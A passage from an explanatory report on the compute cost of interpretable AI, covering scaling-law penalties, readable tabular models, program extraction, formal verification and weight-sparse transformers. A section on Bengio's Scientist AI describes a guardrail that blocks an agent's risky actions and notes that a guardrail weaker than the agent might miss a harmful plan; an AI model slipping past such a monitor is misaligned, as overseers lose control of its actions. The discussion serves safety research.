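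*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 for small language models. It cites earlier studies that found 0.092 to 0.106, and one that found 0.154 with different data. Across that range, the penalty in the example runs from 1.4 to 1.7. The estimate of *L*∞ can matter more. If the ordinary model's excess loss were 0.30 nats, the same gap of 0.03 would mean a penalty of 2.6 at *b* = 0.10. Training interpretable models of several sizes until one matches the ordinary model avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of computation when the penalty is large.

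### Penalties that grow with scale

The compute penalty is a constant factor if both methods have the same exponent, but it grows as the developer trains more capable models if the interpretable method has a smaller one.

Gundlach and colleagues compared older and newer language models and found one penalty that grew with scale and another that hardly changed. The LSTM was a leading design before the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. The researchers also took a modern transformer and undid several improvements made since 2017. This version was less efficient, but its exponent was nearly the same, so its penalty hardly changed with scale.

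A small difference in exponents can produce a large penalty at scale. If the ordinary method has exponent *b* and the interpretable one has a smaller exponent *b*′, the penalty grows in proportion to *C*^(*b*/*b*′ − 1). With exponents of 0.10 and 0.08, it rises 5.6-fold each time *C* rises a thousandfold. An interpretable method that needs twice the ordinary method's computation in a small experiment would then need 11 times as much at a thousand times the scale, and 63 times as much at a million times.

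A growing penalty is worse for a lab than a constant one. If a lab can pay for three times the computation today, it can do the same for its next model with the same share of its budget, but a growing penalty takes a larger share each time. Making the interpretable method three times as efficient eliminates a constant threefold penalty permanently, while a growing penalty soon returns. Because researchers usually try new methods on small models, a growing penalty looks smallest when they are deciding whether to pursue the method.

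For this reason, the fitted exponents for Steerling, a language model that answers through named concepts, are a better guide to future penalties than its penalty at one size. Likewise, a penalty of 100 to 1,000 times for networks with few connections would be much more worrying if it rose with scale. Bad results at small scale don't rule out a method, because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, some algorithms could do worse than their rivals in small experiments and better in large ones.

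### From compute to months

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. The paper puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and compares each model's capability with its training computation. At a sixfold reduction per year, a compute penalty of a factor of *P* equals (12 × ln *P* / ln 6) months of algorithmic progress.

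That is how long a lab on a fixed budget would need to wait before its interpretable model matched today's ordinary ones. The wait is shorter if the lab also uses more computation each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the recent growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times a year. With the algorithmic gains, the combined growth is 15.6 times a year.

| Compute penalty | Wait with a fixed budget | Wait if computation also grows 2.6 times a year |
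|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | 31 months | 20 months |
| 1,000 times | 46 months | 30 months |

Rivals keep improving while the lab catches up to today's level. If they improve at the same rate as the lab and the penalty stays constant, they will still be about as far ahead when it gets there. Ho and colleagues built a capability scale that gives a rough measure of this lead. In their central estimate, a thousandfold difference in training compute corresponds to 1.16 units of capability. The first GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so with a thousandfold penalty, a lab that could train GPT-5 by ordinary methods would get a model slightly weaker than the first GPT-4.

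The sixfold rate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no progress to 50-fold a year. It depends on how much capability a model gains from extra computation, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of models. At 50-fold a year, a 100-fold penalty means a wait of 14 months instead of 31. The rate may also be out of date. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (November 2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If algorithmic progress everywhere also doubled its pace, to 36-fold a year, the waits on a fixed budget would halve.

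The conversion also assumes that algorithmic progress helps the interpretable method as much as the ordinary one. Engineers develop most new techniques for ordinary networks, and some of those techniques may not transfer. Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve equally quickly at every scale, but the LSTM results suggest that the largest gains need large amounts of computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping unless training computation keeps growing. A lab that waits without adding computation could therefore wait much longer than the table suggests.

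*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows that algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it creates new ones. That would help a lab that only wants to match today's models. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that this compute requirement falls around 60-fold a year, but a commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms.

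Developers can also convert a gap in loss into months of progress, but the result depends heavily on the period they choose. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. On that test set, a gap of 0.03 nats equaled 16 months of progress at the earlier rate and a little over two months at the later one. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the sudden change mostly reflects OpenAI fixing its pretraining problems and applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate may be a poor guide to the next few years.

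### How comparisons mislead

The conversions are accurate only if the comparison behind them is fair. If the ordinary model is badly trained, the interpretable method's penalty will look too small. How well a model trains depends on many settings, such as how much each step changes the weights. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of SGD, a simple procedure for adjusting weights. Researchers long thought it was inherently worse than the more elaborate Adam for training transformers, until a later study found that the gap nearly disappears with the right settings. Poor tuning of the interpretable method can also make the penalty look too large, since engineers have spent years refining ordinary transformers. Researchers should put equal effort into tuning both methods at every size they test.

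The ordinary model used for comparison should also be current. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that one series of ever larger transformers would become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but would stay about twice as efficient as standard transformers. An interpretable method could likewise improve steadily against an old baseline without getting any closer to the models a lab would otherwise deploy.

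A developer who combines several interpretable techniques should measure their penalty together. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from a set of improvements and predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but they measured only 7.9 times. Combined penalties may be just as hard to predict from separate measurements.

Both models should have the same training compute, or the researchers should adjust for the difference. If an interpretable model learned from the outputs of a stronger ordinary one, the total should include some of the stronger model's training compute, because the interpretable model's own training run understates the compute needed to build it. Ho and colleagues left such models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress for a similar reason. Researchers should also count inference compute, because a model that matches the other only by using more compute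 per answer still has a penalty, but in use rather than in training.

A penalty is hard to detect on a very easy or very hard benchmark, because both models score close to 100% or close to zero. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which is steep where the difficulty matches the model's ability and flat at either end. On their scale, a tenfold compute penalty lowers capability by about 0.39 units. With an illustrative steepness of 5, that loss lowers the score of a model at GPT-5's level from 68% to 23% on a benchmark of difficulty 2.5. On a benchmark of difficulty 1.0, the model scores above 99.8% with or without the loss.

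Pretraining loss doesn't saturate like this, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as an industry-wide measure of progress. But losses are also hard to compare. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they vary with the data and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If two models predict a whole text equally well, but one model's tokenizer cuts it into 10% fewer tokens, that model's loss per token is 11% higher. At a loss of 2 nats, this creates a false gap of 0.22 nats, seven times the gap in the worked example. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same tokenizer for both models or by measuring loss per character.

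More seriously, pretraining loss covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. An interpretable model could match an ordinary one on pretraining loss but end up less capable because it gains less from reinforcement learning.

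A small gap in pretraining loss can mean a large gap in ability. Du and colleagues (2024) found that loss predicts performance on a range of tasks regardless of a model's size, but that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold. If an ordinary model's loss is just below the threshold and an interpretable model's is just above it, the interpretable model may be useless for those tasks.

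Small differences in accuracy per step become large over long tasks. Suppose an ordinary model completes each step correctly 99% of the time and an interpretable one 98% of the time. If steps succeed or fail independently and a single mistake ruins the result, the ordinary model finishes 37% of hundred-step jobs and the interpretable one 13%. A developer who wants an agent for such work should therefore compare the models on complete jobs of realistic length.

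## Replacing the network with something readable

The most direct way to get an interpretable system is to avoid using a neural network. For some tasks, a developer can train a model short enough to print on one page and lose little or no accuracy. This is not true of the tasks that worry alignment researchers most, so several groups are trying to extract something just as readable from more capable systems, or to build it around them.

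### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, in which the first one that applies gives the answer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a complete one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A decision tree is similar, except that each answer determines the next question.

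The list looks handwritten, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules).

The number *λ* is the accuracy a developer will give up to make the list one rule shorter. If *λ* is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. Older methods add conditions one at a time without looking ahead, and Rudin writes that they might use 200 conditions when 5 would work just as well.

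Finding the best short model can take a lot of computation, although CORELS needed less than a minute for this one. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the methods that explicitly optimise for small models took significantly longer to train.

A scoring system adds up points instead. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and it subtracts a point for being 40 or over. Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores two points, which means a risk of 73.1%.

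Additive models replace the points with curves. Gao and colleagues give the general form as

*F*(*x*) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …,

where *f*₀ is a baseline and each other *f* is a curve that depends on a single input. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples trains such a model to predict whether applicants will repay a mortgage. The baseline is 1.8. One applicant's income contributes −0.3, her existing debts −1.2 and her six years in the same job +0.3, for a total of 0.6. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−*F*)), turns this into a 65% chance of repayment. If her debts had contributed nothing, it would have been 86%. These numbers are the whole computation, so the explanation is faithful by construction. An auditor who suspects that addresses matter can look at the curve for addresses.

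A plain additive model misses effects that depend on a combination of two inputs, such as a debt that is manageable only at a high income. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, adds terms for selected pairs of inputs, which people can read as heat maps. It builds its curves by boosting, which makes many small corrections, each fitted to the errors that remain.

### The asthma error

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. The best neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor. But a rule-learning program trained on the same records produced the strange rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

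The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept asthma patients' death rate low. The researchers decided against using the neural network because, although they could have corrected for asthma, they had no way to find out what similar mistakes it had learned.

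Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. Their additive model with pair terms had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model had learned the asthma error too, but this time the researchers could see it and could remove or redraw that term. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason.

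More testing on the hospitals' records would not have caught the error, because doctors had given asthmatic patients in the test set the same extra care, so a model that had learned the pattern would score better. The study is therefore good evidence that readable models can reveal faults that tests miss. But finding the error also depended on readers who knew that asthma is dangerous, and someone without medical training could have read the same curve and seen nothing wrong.

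### Rudin's case against the trade-off

On the pneumonia data, the readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this is common and rejects as a myth the idea that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She criticises a graph from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain but is not based on data. The ranking that Muehlhauser cited in 2013, by contrast, compared real methods.

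Rudin's claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as age, income or number of prior arrests. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team built an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that the interpretable and black-box models performed equally well. In her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did.

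Rudin's best-known comparison is weaker evidence. The short rule list for predicting arrests is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Matching it doesn't show that a rule list can match the best machine learning methods, although Rudin cites other studies that found the two about equally good at this task.

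The comparison does show a practical advantage of short models. Rudin considers what happens if clerks mistype 1% of entries. With 130 entries per person, 73% of forms would contain at least one error. With only age, sex and number of prior offences, 3% would.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. She calls the set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one the "Rashomon set". The name alludes to Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If err(*f*) is a model's error and *f*\* is the best model, the set contains every *f* with

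err(*f*) ≤ err(*f*\*) + *ε*

for some small tolerance *ε*. With limited data, many models that work quite differently can fall within the tolerance. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes functions that a simpler one can approximate well, so it probably includes a simple model too. Rudin suspects that this is common because very different algorithms often score about the same on the same data.

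This is an argument about likelihood, and it depends on the problem. Arrests are hard to predict, and no model does it very well. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a test of that size can hardly distinguish models whose accuracy differs by one point. Developers of language models, by contrast, test on enormous amounts of text and can detect tiny differences in loss. Many different networks may reach the same loss, but they could all be long. A model that can name the capital of every country has to store nearly two hundred answers, however cleverly someone writes it.

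Even when a simple and accurate model exists, developers have to find it. If many models fit equally well, a small change to the data may produce a different one with a different explanation. The bank's curves show how its model predicts repayment, but an equally accurate model might rely on different factors.

### How large the gap is on data in tables

Several large comparisons test Rudin's claim. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data (data in rows and columns). This agrees with an older finding by the statistician David Hand, described in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine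 Learning Models* (2020), that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

Results are less favourable on a tougher test. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept the 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks. To help each of sixteen kinds of model perform at its best, they tried up to 200 settings for each and combined the most useful ones into an ensemble. They ranked the models by Elo rating, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times out of eleven. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000.

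Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the leaderboard as it stood on 10 June 2026. The ratings below are for each model's best configuration. The last column shows the percentage by which the best method on each dataset had a lower error than the listed model, averaged across datasets.

| Model | Kind | Elo, 2025 | Elo, June 2026 | Distance from the best, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained transformer | – | 1,673 | – |
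| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,569 | 1,513 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,532 | 1,433 | 8.3% |
| EBM | Additive, with pairs | 1,292 | 1,272 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic | Weighted sum | 919 | 962 | 30.6% |

In 2025, the EBM's Elo rating was 240 points below that of LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, so LightGBM should have predicted better on about 80% of datasets. But Elo ratings mostly reflect how often a model wins, rather than by how much. Judging by the last column, the EBM's typical error was roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's. If LightGBM had an AUC of 0.900, the EBM's would be about 0.893. A bank might well accept that loss to have a model it can read.

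The gap also depends on how much effort goes into the opaque model. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM had nearly equal ratings, 1,202 and 1,206. Tuning and ensembling raised LightGBM's rating by 326 points and the EBM's by only 90. This may help explain why Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off while Erickson and colleagues found a clear gap, although the datasets also differed. The EBM's best rating also comes from an ensemble of several EBMs, so an auditor has more than one set of curves to read.

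The readable model, an EBM, made predictions faster than LightGBM. After tuning but without the ensemble, the EBM took 0.02 seconds per thousand predictions and LightGBM took 0.33.

The best opaque models have since moved further ahead. TabPFN-3 is a transformer that takes a whole training table as input and predicts the missing answers without any tuning for that table. In June 2026 it led the EBM by 401 Elo points. A year earlier, the EBM trailed the top model by 277. Elo ratings shift when new models join the pool, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the EBM has clearly not been catching up.

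Simpler models can lose much more performance than EBMs. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight, on seven datasets. Decision trees scored between 0.015 and 0.19 below XGBoost, another method based on boosted trees. Logistic regression came within 0.015 of XGBoost on one dataset, but on another it scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974. The best readable method also varies. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, led fairly consistently on tasks that involved predicting a number, but no method led consistently on tasks that involved choosing between two classes.

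Most of these tests split past cases at random into training and test sets, but a bank lends to future applicants, whose circumstances may differ. *Beyond IID* (2026) therefore includes tasks where the test cases come from a later period than the training data, or from groups, such as hospitals, that the model has never seen. On its 142 datasets, pretrained models like TabPFN were strongest on small tables, while older tree-based and neural methods still won on very large tables and on unseen groups. It did not test EBMs, so it doesn't show whether the penalty for readability grows or shrinks when conditions change. The asthma error is a reason to think it could shrink, because people can remove a pattern they know will not last.

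### Inputs that mean nothing by themselves

An additive model is readable because each of its inputs already means something. A curve for income makes sense because people know what income is. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a curve for the redness of one pixel would be uninformative, because that pixel may show part of a dog in one picture and part of a sofa in the next. If the camera moves slightly, nearly all the numbers change while the scene stays the same. Rudin agrees that it makes no sense to look for a model that uses only a few pixels.

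A word's meaning depends on the words around it. An additive model that gives each word a score cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", because both contain the same words. Adding a term for every pair in a vocabulary of 50,000 words would require about 1.25 billion terms and would still miss most of a paragraph's meaning. Gao and colleagues write that simple transparent models were not expressive enough for complex language tasks. The task of an agent that acts in the world is even less like the mortgage table, because its input is everything that has happened so far and its output is a long series of actions with no single correct answer.

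A network can turn pixels or words into useful features, but then those features need explaining. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. She reports that such classifiers are about as accurate as the networks they derive from. The comparisons determine the answer, but a neural network still computes the similarity. A person can see which two heads the network matched, but not whether it matched them by shape, colour or the blur in the background.

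Another approach keeps the readable curves and stacks them in layers. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection is a curve that people can plot, and researchers can sometimes simplify a small trained network into a formula. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that larger Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are slow, unstable to train and less accurate than ordinary networks. Stacking also makes the curves harder to interpret, because the input to a curve in the fifth layer, for example, is a mixture of the fourth layer's outputs that nobody has a name for.

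### Turning a trained network into a program

If people cannot write down the solution to a problem, a network might find it and a program might then translate it into code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues did this for small problems in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). Their method, MIPS, trains a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates an internal state after each item. MIPS looks for the smallest network that solves the task, simplifies its weights, and checks whether its internal states fall on a regular grid. If they do, MIPS labels each state with an integer, lists how the state changes with each input, and searches for a short formula that fits the list. It then writes the result as Python code.

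A network that reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd needs only two states, 0 for even and 1 for odd. A zero leaves the state alone and a one switches it, so the list of transitions has four entries. The formula "add the input to the state and keep the remainder after dividing by 2" fits all four. Anyone who knows some programming can check that code using this formula is right for strings of any length.

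On a benchmark of 62 such tasks, MIPS produced a working program for 32. GPT-4, which wrote code from its general knowledge, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, so the two together solved 43. When extraction succeeds, the program loses no accuracy and usually takes much less compute to run than the network. The drawback is that MIPS extracted no program for 30 of the tasks.

These were tasks that people could have programmed themselves, and the method works only if the network's states form a regular pattern. Language models also store very many facts and rough associations, so a faithful translation of one would probably have Muehlhauser's problem of size. Programmers could run their usual tools on a billion lines of Python, but if the variable names were meaningless, the code would be as hard to understand as the original weights.

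Rudin points out that a large logical model can still give small explanations. A balanced decision tree with about a million endpoints reaches each answer after twenty questions, so a person can find out why a bank refused one application by reading twenty lines. That is enough for an applicant who wants to appeal, but alignment researchers would also need to check the other endpoints, either themselves or with software.

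### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of systems that rely on checking by software. These systems have three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the AI will satisfy the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it will fail to.

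For example, suppose a controller fills a water tank. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 2 litres a minute while the valve is open and never rises while it is closed. The specification requires that a tank starting below 100 litres never exceed 100. If the controller checks the level every minute and keeps the valve closed whenever the level is above 98 litres, the tank will meet the specification. Someone can verify this without knowing how the controller decides when to open the valve at lower levels, so an opaque neural network can make that decision. But the proof holds only if no rain gets in, because the world model doesn't include rain.

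Unlike Rudin's approach, this one lets the developer keep the capable network. Only the world model, the specification and the proof have to be readable. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a small, trustworthy program can check one, so developers could even let an untrusted AI search for it. However, the system may take only actions that somebody can prove safe, so if proofs are hard to find, it will be barred from many useful actions that are harmless.

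Engineers have proved properties of small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network always gives a certain kind of advice when another plane is in a certain region. In 2024 the British research agency ARIA began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach for much more complex systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* presents a framework and does not measure the penalty for using it.

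The most serious difficulty is the world model. Engineers know the equations that aircraft follow, but nobody has equations for how a company's staff will respond to an email. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that nobody has models or data detailed enough to connect the two for the threats people worry about most. A world model that covered medicine, politics and computer security would also be huge, so reading it could be as hopeless as reading a network. But each part of it would cover a known subject, unlike the parts of a network, so specialists could divide up the checking. Epidemiologists, for example, could check the part on epidemics against data. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow, well-understood systems such as power grids, and least promising for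 a general assistant.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed a system that would learn its own world model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) under the name Scientist AI. Its purpose is to explain and predict, with no goals of its own to pursue in the world. One part generates theories that could account for the data. The other part answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, with more weight on theories that are more probable given the data:

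*P*(answer) = sum over theories *T* of *P*(answer, if *T* is true) × *P*(*T*, given the data).

The authors suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.01% under a theory with a probability of 90%, and 5% under a rival theory with a probability of 10%. The weighted average is about 0.51%. With a limit of 0.1%, the guardrail blocks the action, whereas a system that relied only on the most probable theory would allow it.

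This belongs partly to what Carlsmith called a "new paradigm", but it still uses machine learning. There are too many possible theories to list, so neural networks would generate them and approximate the average. People might be able to read the theories, but the networks that choose and weigh them would remain opaque. Bengio and his co-authors argue that the approximation should improve as the system uses more computation. The proposal does not include a measurement of how much extra computation the method needs. Running the guardrail would add computation to every action, and a guardrail much weaker than the agent might fail to detect a harmful plan. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

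Theories that predict human behaviour well may also be too long for anyone to read in full. But when the guardrail blocks an action, an engineer can find which theory contributed most to the estimate and read only that one. In the example, it is the rival theory, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.51%. This doesn't help with harmful actions that the guardrail allows, because nobody would think to look at those until after they had caused harm.

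## Training networks with few connections

Bengio's guardrail would still rely on neural networks that nobody can understand. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make such networks understandable by removing nearly all of their connections. If each neuron had a few dozen connections instead of thousands, people might be able to trace an output back to its causes.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. The machine learning conference ICML published the paper in 2026. Leo Gao is not the Gao who surveyed interpretable language models.

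### Keeping only the largest weights

The team trained a transformer much like GPT-2 on Python code. After each weight update in otherwise ordinary training, they kept a fixed share of the weights in each matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Suppose a matrix holds the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, and the procedure keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.9 and −0.7, and sets the rest to zero. The next adjustment still applies to all five weights, so if a removed connection would reduce the error a lot, its weight can grow larger in magnitude than one of the two kept weights and replace it.

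Training starts with a dense network and gradually lowers the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of the run. The largest and sparsest models did better when this reduction took 80% of the run. Training also allowed at most a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero on any given input.

Since the limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, designers can widen the network without raising it. Doubling the number of units on both sides of a matrix quadruples the number of possible connections. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each unit has half as many connections on average, and the connections can be arranged in more ways during training.

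### Searching for circuits

Even a very sparse network is too large to read in full, so the team looked for the circuit behind one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" comes next.

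A pruning program then gives every node an on-off switch, called a mask. A node is a single neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. When the program switches a node off, it freezes the node at its average value over the training text, so the node no longer carries information about the current input. The program adjusts the switches to minimise

(loss on the task) + *c* × (number of nodes left on),

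where *c* sets how strongly it favours small circuits. A switch that is either on or off has no slope for training to follow, so the program uses a smooth approximation to work out which way to move each one. It looks for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the average number of edges in these circuits, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They admit that a small circuit isn't necessarily one that people can understand, so they studied the circuits for three tasks by hand, which took a researcher about a day per task.

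### Closing a string and counting brackets

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called channels, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Layers of ordinary neurons process each token separately, while attention layers move information between tokens. An attention head compares a number from the current token, the query, with a number from each earlier token, the key. It then copies another number, the value, mainly from the tokens that match best.

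The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and a second becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so it attends to the opening mark and not to the tokens in between. It uses the second neuron's output as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The model then predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

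Gao and colleagues could draw this circuit in full. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team is therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

In the bracket-counting task, the model must predict whether a Python list ends with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. Channels in the model mark each opening bracket. One attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a channel that represents depth. A second head responds only if the average is high enough, and the model then predicts two closing brackets.

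An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the second head responds to averages above 0.07. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give 0.10, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the inner list grows until the text has 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model predicts only one.

Gao and colleagues found that the full model, with no part switched off, made this mistake on long lists. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the description of the circuit had predicted a failure in models that nobody had analyzed. Anyone relying on an explanation should demand this kind of test.

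The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the string circuit. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers had to remove some redundant parts by hand. They think the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. They only partly explain how the network does the third task, tracking a variable's type.

### Sixteen times smaller, hundreds of times more expensive

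At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense models. Making a model of fixed total size sparser shrank its circuits but raised its loss. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. A developer can therefore avoid some of the trade-off by building a much larger network in which most weights are zero.

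Training networks with few connections has worked only at small scale. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes that limit as a challenge and the extra computation as substantial.

Networks with few connections need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary networks, both to train and to run. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, a lab on a fixed budget would have to wait about two and a half to four years for better algorithms to make up the difference. A lab can't tell from this range whether the gap grows with scale.

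Much of the penalty comes from hardware. The chips that train AI models are fast because they move weights in large rectangular blocks and multiply whole blocks at once. In the sparsest models, only about 33 weights in a 128 by 256 block would be nonzero, but the chip would still fetch and multiply all 32,768. The parts of the chip that can skip scattered zeros are much slower. On Nvidia's H100, the units for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion.

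Those speeds suggest that skipping zeros should be faster once fewer than about 6% of weights are nonzero. The team found it faster below 1%. But training needs dense arithmetic even then, because it involves computing an adjustment for every weight, including the zeros, before selecting which weights to keep. The researchers did not build their faster routines into training, because doing so would have slowed down their experiments. Better engineering could therefore reduce the slowdown in training, but they don't think it could eliminate it. A chip that sends each weight to its own destination needs extra wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic, so even specialised hardware would be slower than hardware for dense networks.

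For these reasons, Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), a forum post about the paper, Gao said that the main hope was to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. Understanding it could help develop a general theory of how such systems think. In reply, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. In the paper, Gao and colleagues also expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and think people may need AI to make sense of them.

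### Using sparse models to explain dense ones

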